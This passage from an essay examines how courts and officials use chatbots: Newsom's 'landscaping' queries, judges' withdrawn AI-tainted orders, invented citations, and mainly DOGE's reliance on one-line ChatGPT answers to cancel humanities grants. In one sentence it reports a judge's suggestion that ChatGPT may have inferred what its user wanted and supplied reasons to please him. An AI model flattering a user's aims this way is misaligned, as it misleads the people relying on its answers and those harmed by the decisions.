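Newsom delegated more with his second question about landscaping than with his first. He first asked how people use the word, which a judge might otherwise look up in a dictionary. He then asked whether the word applies to a trampoline, which was almost exactly what the insurer and its customer were arguing about. In *Deleon*, he asked only what the phrase meant and applied the answers to the robbery himself.

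A chatbot's answer usually includes reasons as well. Newsom was impressed by the coherence of ChatGPT's explanation that the trampoline would change how the yard looked and functioned. A judge can accept or reject such reasons on their merits, as she does the arguments in lawyers' briefs. But when an argument persuades her, she has learned that the reading is defensible, not that most people share it. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky has asked Claude to write an opinion for a conclusion he chose in advance, and found the result persuasive. A judge could therefore get a good argument for either side, which would help her test her own view but not estimate how many speakers share it.

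Unikowsky has also asked Claude to decide cases itself. According to Grimmelmann and colleagues, he gave it the briefs in 37 Supreme Court cases, and it reached the Court's result in 27. He often found Claude's reasoning more convincing than the Court's, so he did not count the other ten simply as errors. If he was right, the Court's decisions can't be used to measure Claude's accuracy, and readers have to rely on his judgement instead.

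He has proposed that AI could make the first decision on veterans' benefit claims, with a right of appeal to a human judge. The right of appeal would help only the claimants who use it.

Companies can already agree to give AI a larger role. One start-up sells an AI arbitrator, and Arbel and Hoffman suggest that contracts name in advance the model whose reading a court should consider. This would stop each side from looking for a favourable model once a dispute begins. But it would not settle how to word the question, and the prenuptial agreement shows how much the wording can matter. Its developer may also have withdrawn the model by the time a court needs it.

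It also matters whether a judge forms a view before consulting a chatbot. Arbel and Hoffman mention a judge in India who asked ChatGPT about bail practice in 2023 and put the result in a section headed "Post-Reasoning". If that heading is accurate, the judge reached a view before seeing the chatbot's answer, as the trainee radiologist should.

### Why it helps to publish the question

Because Newsom printed his questions and the answers he got, Grimmelmann and colleagues could repeat the questions, change the wording and show how fragile the "yes" was. A losing party could do the same on appeal. If Newsom had read ChatGPT's answer privately and then written that "landscaping" plainly includes trampolines, nobody could have checked how he reached that conclusion.

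A published opinion shows the prompts a judge kept, but not necessarily those she tried and dropped, and the parties see it only after she has ruled. A judge who wants real criticism could send them her questions, the name of the exact model and all its answers before she rules, and invite each side to propose other wordings. If sensible wordings produced different answers, she would know that the chatbot had not settled the matter. Arbel and Hoffman's proposal that courts treat a model's prediction as "ordinary, contestable evidence" seems to require something like this.

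Few uses of AI in court are as visible as Newsom's. In a December 2025 survey that Arbel and Hoffman cite, 61.6 per cent of the federal judges who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work. Hardly any of this use appears in published opinions. The figure covers everything from searching documents to drafting, and judges interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

### Two orders that judges withdrew

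Undisclosed use of AI can introduce errors into court rulings, as two cases from July 2025 show. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out invented quotations and misreported outcomes of earlier cases. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi replaced an order that had blocked a state law on diversity programmes in education. His first version named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that were not in the law.

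Both judges explained themselves in letters to Senator Charles Grassley, who published them that October. Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and against his chambers' policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public information about the case. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

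Neither judge had asked a chatbot what a word meant, and neither seems to have known that staff were using one. Newsom, by contrast, chose a narrow question, told readers what he had done and made the decision himself. The staff used AI for research and drafting. Drafting an order is more than organisational labour, because it includes choosing the facts and cases on which the decision depends. Both judges accepted responsibility and tightened their procedures, but lawyers fined for filing invented citations could fairly ask why the judges faced no comparable penalty.

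The federal courts' administrative office had issued interim guidance on 31 July 2025, days after the two withdrawals. It allows judges and staff to use AI but advises them to check everything an AI system produces and not to delegate core judicial functions, such as deciding cases. It also asks them to consider whether to disclose their use, and encourages individual courts to write their own policies. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated that October, is more specific. It says AI can help with summaries and administrative work, but recommends against using it for legal analysis or for research that the judge can't verify.

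Newsom's questions would fit more easily under the American guidance than the English. Asking what a word ordinarily means is arguably legal analysis, but he did not let the answer decide the case. A duty to check a chatbot's output is also harder to meet for claims about meaning than for citations. The lawyers in New Jersey could look up the quoted cases and see that the quotations were not in them, but a judge checking a chatbot's claim about how ordinary people use "landscaping" would have to ask ordinary people.

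## Humanities grants cancelled on ChatGPT's answers

In March 2025 a US official named Justin Fox asked ChatGPT which of more than 1,100 federal grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a loose name for efforts to include groups that have faced discrimination and to treat them fairly. Fox worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Donald Trump had set up that January. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds books, museums, archives and teaching, had awarded the grants. Judge Newsom published the questions he put to chatbots, so anyone could repeat them, but even the NEH's acting head did not know that Fox had asked ChatGPT about the grants. In early April DOGE cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million.

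Several scholarly associations, a writers' guild and some of the people who had lost their grants sued. On 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no power to make them. Her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) reconstructs from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony how DOGE chose the grants.

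### From description to cancellation

In executive orders, Trump told agencies to end DEI grants as far as the law allowed. In response, NEH staff reviewed grants awarded since January 2021, when Joe Biden took office. They rated each grant's connection to DEI, environmental justice and "gender ideology" as high, medium, low or not applicable.

Fox and a colleague, Nate Cavanaugh, first met NEH's leaders on 12 March. Both were in their twenties and had no previous experience in government or in judging humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay", "equality" and "melting pot", and sorted grants under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants".

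The two men then took over the staff's spreadsheet. A panel of outside experts, NEH's staff and a council of private citizens had normally reviewed each project before the chair approved it. Fox and Cavanaugh read only the short descriptions, not the applications or the earlier assessments. Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated "not applicable", so he gave ChatGPT the descriptions and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a factual answer under 120 characters, beginning with "Yes" or "No" and followed by a brief explanation. He did not define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

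One description was for a documentary about the Colfax massacre of 1873, in which white attackers killed dozens of Black people in Louisiana. ChatGPT classed the film as DEI because it explored an event that had significantly affected Black civil rights. Fox copied explanations like this one into a "DEI Rationale" column in the spreadsheets that DOGE used to choose which grants to cancel. Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, did not think the film was DEI, but DOGE cancelled the grant. When a lawyer later asked Fox why the film counted as DEI, he said, "It's focused on a singular race."

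The Colfax film was at least about race. Many of the other answers relied on much weaker connections.

| What the grant was for | Why ChatGPT called it DEI |
|---|---|
| A whaling museum's new pavilion, with a whale skeleton | It would create an "inclusive and impactful experience" |
| Digitising radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra | It would share valuable cultural heritage |
| An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | It would help people understand Roman history and law |
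| A history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes | It showed the industry's influence on officials |

In its own description, the museum listed "inclusive" among the qualities it wanted the exhibition to have. The only connection to DEI in the answer about plastics was the tag "#DEI" at the end, and the answer was well over 120 characters long. Anyone who read these answers carefully could have seen that something was wrong.

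McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred what Fox wanted and supplied reasons to please him. That is possible, since chatbots tend to agree with their users, but the wording of the question may be enough to explain the results. "At all" allows even a slight connection to count, and most work in the humanities is about some group's culture or history.

ChatGPT sometimes answered "No", as it did for a programme in which veterans and other people in West Texas would discuss literature about war, explaining that it focused on veterans. It answered "Yes" for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, saying that it would recognise their contributions. The projects differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that naming an ethnic minority could be enough to change the answer.

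### What a "No" was worth

On 1 April McDonald wrote to Fox that there was no justification for cancelling a project if the spreadsheet made clear it had no DEI component. He added, "it's your decision". Cavanaugh later testified that he and Fox had rejected the recommendation.

DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, so it cancelled roughly 97 per cent. The grants it spared were mostly for archival projects, such as the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein. Of the cancelled grants, 1,057 had a DEI label and about 400 did not. McMahon found that DOGE had targeted the unlabelled grants because they dated from Biden's presidency. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*, Fox and Cavanaugh testified that they also looked for grants they believed contributed to debt.

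Cavanaugh confirmed that no grant related to DEI could go on the list to keep. A grant was therefore cancelled if ChatGPT answered "Yes", and a "No" gave it little protection. DOGE acted on ChatGPT's answers when they supported cancellation, whereas the trainee doctor would accept a well-tested X-ray system's answer whether or not she had hoped for it. DOGE would probably have cancelled most of the grants without ChatGPT's answers, but they gave it what looked like an individual reason for each one. Two people would have taken far longer to write a thousand such reasons by hand.

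The recipients did not see those reasons. Their letters said that the grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities and that NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. The letters carried McDonald's name, but DOGE had drafted them, typed his signature and sent them from an address outside NEH. McDonald said he did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT and did not consider AI an appropriate tool for the job. A recipient who asked him for an explanation would have been asking someone who had not chosen which grants to cancel and did not know where the reasons came from.

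### What the ruling says about AI

McMahon based her decision on three grounds:

- Congress gave authority over NEH's grants to its chair and gave none to DOGE, which the government had told the Supreme Court was purely advisory.
- The First Amendment, which protects free speech, does not allow officials to cancel grants because they dislike the views expressed or associate the grants with a previous president.
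- The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection does not allow them to cancel grants because a project is about people of a particular race, religion or sex.

McMahon ordered the government to withdraw the letters and barred it from spending the money elsewhere on the basis of the cancellations, but did not order it to pay the grants immediately. The government appealed on 6 July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, which still listed the case as ongoing in late August. In August, McMahon also ordered that 2.5 per cent of the money be held back in case the recipients' lawyers are owed a fee.

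Most of the ruling would still apply if Fox had never used ChatGPT. DOGE would have lacked authority to cancel the grants even if its staff had read every application carefully. It could single out grants from the Biden years without AI, and Fox was searching for words like "gay" and "indigenous" before he met NEH's leaders. The free-speech ground would also hold if ChatGPT had made no mistakes. McMahon wrote that it did not matter whether a DEI label was correct, because the government had cancelled grants for the views it believed they expressed.

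Her narrower holding about AI is that AI-generated classifications become the government's own for constitutional purposes when the government adopts them as part of an official action. She did not say that agencies may never use a chatbot to sort grants.

McMahon also left open whether relying on unchecked one-line answers is unlawful in itself. The claim that the cancellations were "arbitrary and capricious" would have raised this question most directly, since US law requires agencies to examine the relevant evidence and explain their decisions satisfactorily. She did not decide that claim, because the other grounds were enough and recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear it. Her ruling therefore does not settle the case of an agency that had legal authority and a lawful criterion but used a chatbot carelessly.

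The law firm Feldesman's note *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* (2026) says the ruling may provide a framework for challenging other grant terminations in which agencies used similar technology. The ruling should help plaintiffs when officials blame the tool. But a district court's decision does not bind other courts, and the appeals court could still overturn this one.

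### The "intermediary step" defence

Fox testified that ChatGPT's answers were only an "intermediary step". The government's lawyers said he had used ChatGPT to bring out the context in the descriptions, and suggested that ChatGPT had done any classification by viewpoint. These arguments are hard to reconcile, because if the answers were only a step, people made the decisions and are responsible for them, whereas classifying the grants would be much more than a step.

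McMahon rejected both. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and set the criterion. She compared the government's argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it." She found no evidence that Fox or Cavanaugh had meaningfully reviewed ChatGPT's reasons. Neither Fox nor the government could name a grant that Fox had decided not to cancel after reading ChatGPT's reason and disagreeing with it.

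The lack of any overruled answer is good but not conclusive evidence, because Fox may have agreed with ChatGPT, as some people in the puzzle experiments may have done. He said he agreed with some of its answers, including one about *My Underground Mother*, a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust. ChatGPT had classed the film as DEI for addressing gender-based violence and amplifying marginalised voices. Fox testified in January 2026 that it was "inherently related to DEI", but this was nearly ten months after the cancellation, so it does not show what he thought at the time, or whether he thought about the film at all. If he did agree at the time, the classification was his own, which does little to help the government. It is also hard to believe that anyone who considered the whale skeleton would have agreed with ChatGPT's answer about it.

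McMahon's conclusion seems right even apart from the law. Fox and Cavanaugh chose the word "DEI" and decided what would happen to any grant it applied to, but they left its meaning to ChatGPT. They had handed over an essential part of the judgement, which is close to what Mühlhoff warns about when officials use AI to terminate contracts. They were still responsible for the criterion, but because they had not defined it, they could explain their decisions only by repeating what ChatGPT had written.

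### When the mistake is an invented fact

McMahon pointed out that lawyers caught using citations invented by AI could have blamed ChatGPT too, but most had accepted their punishment. A US lawyer who signs a court filing is responsible for its contents, regardless of who or what drafted it. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for relying on court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. In September 2025 a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from earlier cases were invented.

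The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It had passed 500 cases by November 2025 and was growing by a few every day. Many cases involve people representing themselves, and not all ended in a penalty. The database leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed.

In another case from 2025, *Lacey v. State Farm*, a retired judge handling a dispute for a California court found a brief persuasive, so he looked up the decisions it cited and discovered that some did not exist. He could detect this error without reconsidering his view of the law. He ordered the two law firms responsible to pay about $31,000.

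Deloitte had a similar problem in Australia, where the government had paid the consulting firm about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. After Deloitte's report came out in 2025, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. That October, Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

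The department said the corrections did not affect the report's substance or recommendations. This may well be true, but it is much harder to check than a reference. The refund was a response to errors that an outsider could prove. To find out whether AI influenced the findings, a reader has to check whether the evidence about the welfare system supports them.

### When the mistake is a classification

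The NEH spreadsheets contained few errors of that kind. The whaling museum did want an inclusive exhibition, and an edition of Roman laws would help people understand Roman law. The main problem was the inference from such true statements that a project was DEI, though McMahon also mentions ChatGPT's tendency to hallucinate. No database can show that this inference is wrong, so someone has to reread the project's description, decide what DEI means and make a new judgement.

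That takes time. Suppose that a careful reader needed half an hour for each grant, including a look at the application. Going through the 1,057 grants labelled as DEI would take

1,057 × 0.5 ≈ 530 hours,

or about 13 working weeks for one person. DOGE sent out most of its cancellations three weeks after first meeting NEH's leaders. And at the end of the 13 weeks, another careful reader might still disagree about many of the grants, because nobody had defined the term.

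People also need to know that a classification exists before they can dispute it. A lawyer who receives a brief with invented cases can see the citations and has a strong motive to check them. The grant recipients had the motive, but their letters did not mention ChatGPT or DEI. The record the government first gave the court contained 27 documents, none of which showed how DOGE had chosen the grants. McMahon ordered the government to produce more in December 2025, and the use of ChatGPT emerged only in the roughly 3,700 documents that followed. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, points readers to the two main spreadsheets (ACLS, 2026), which became public in March 2026, 11 months after the grants were cancelled.

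Outsiders can now check these classifications, as Grimmelmann and colleagues did with Newsom's question about landscaping. McMahon did some of this by setting the descriptions beside the reasons, but she chose striking examples and did not say how many labels were doubtful. A fairer estimate would need a random sample of perhaps 100 descriptions, a written definition of DEI and several readers who gave their own answers before seeing ChatGPT's. Such a study would be useful, but too late to help anyone whose fellowship year had already passed.

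The lawyers paid fines and Deloitte lost part of its fee, but Fox and Cavanaugh owe nothing under the ruling, because the plaintiffs sued them only as officials and asked for no damages. McMahon also refused to penalise the government for deleted messages, because the plaintiffs had won without them and had not proved that anyone meant to hide evidence. If her decision survives the appeal, it will undo the cancellations.

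### Whether a person would have done better

A defender of ChatGPT could say that the question was at fault. Anyone told to find grants that relate "at all" to an undefined idea would flag far too many, and a tired person on the nine-hundredth description might do worse than a machine. Fox's keyword search supports this. His list included "citizenship" and "solidarity", and a search for such words flags a description regardless of what the sentence means. If DOGE would otherwise have relied on that list, ChatGPT may have been an improvement.

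There is some evidence on the other side. NEH's staff also had to work with vague terms from the executive orders, but they rated as "not applicable" the grants that Fox then gave to ChatGPT to find more to cancel. McDonald disagreed with several of ChatGPT's answers when lawyers showed them to him. One was about a project to digitise flap books, which have paper parts that readers lift, while keeping the flaps working. ChatGPT had said this promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts", and McDonald said the answer "mischaracterizes the grant".

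The comparison is imperfect, though, because the staff had four ratings to choose from instead of two, knew the programmes well, and may have wanted to protect them. McDonald was also testifying about decisions that had embarrassed his agency. Still, the comparison shows that people who knew the field could work under the same orders without finding DEI in a flap book. A current chatbot might also do so if it had the full application, a definition of DEI and permission to answer "unclear", none of which Fox's instructions provided.

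Better answers from ChatGPT would probably have saved few of the grants. McDonald, a human reviewer, objected before most of the cancellations took effect, and DOGE overruled him. A reviewer with more influence could have begun by asking Fox and Cavanaugh what they meant by DEI. According to Techdirt, both men struggled when lawyers asked them to define it under oath.
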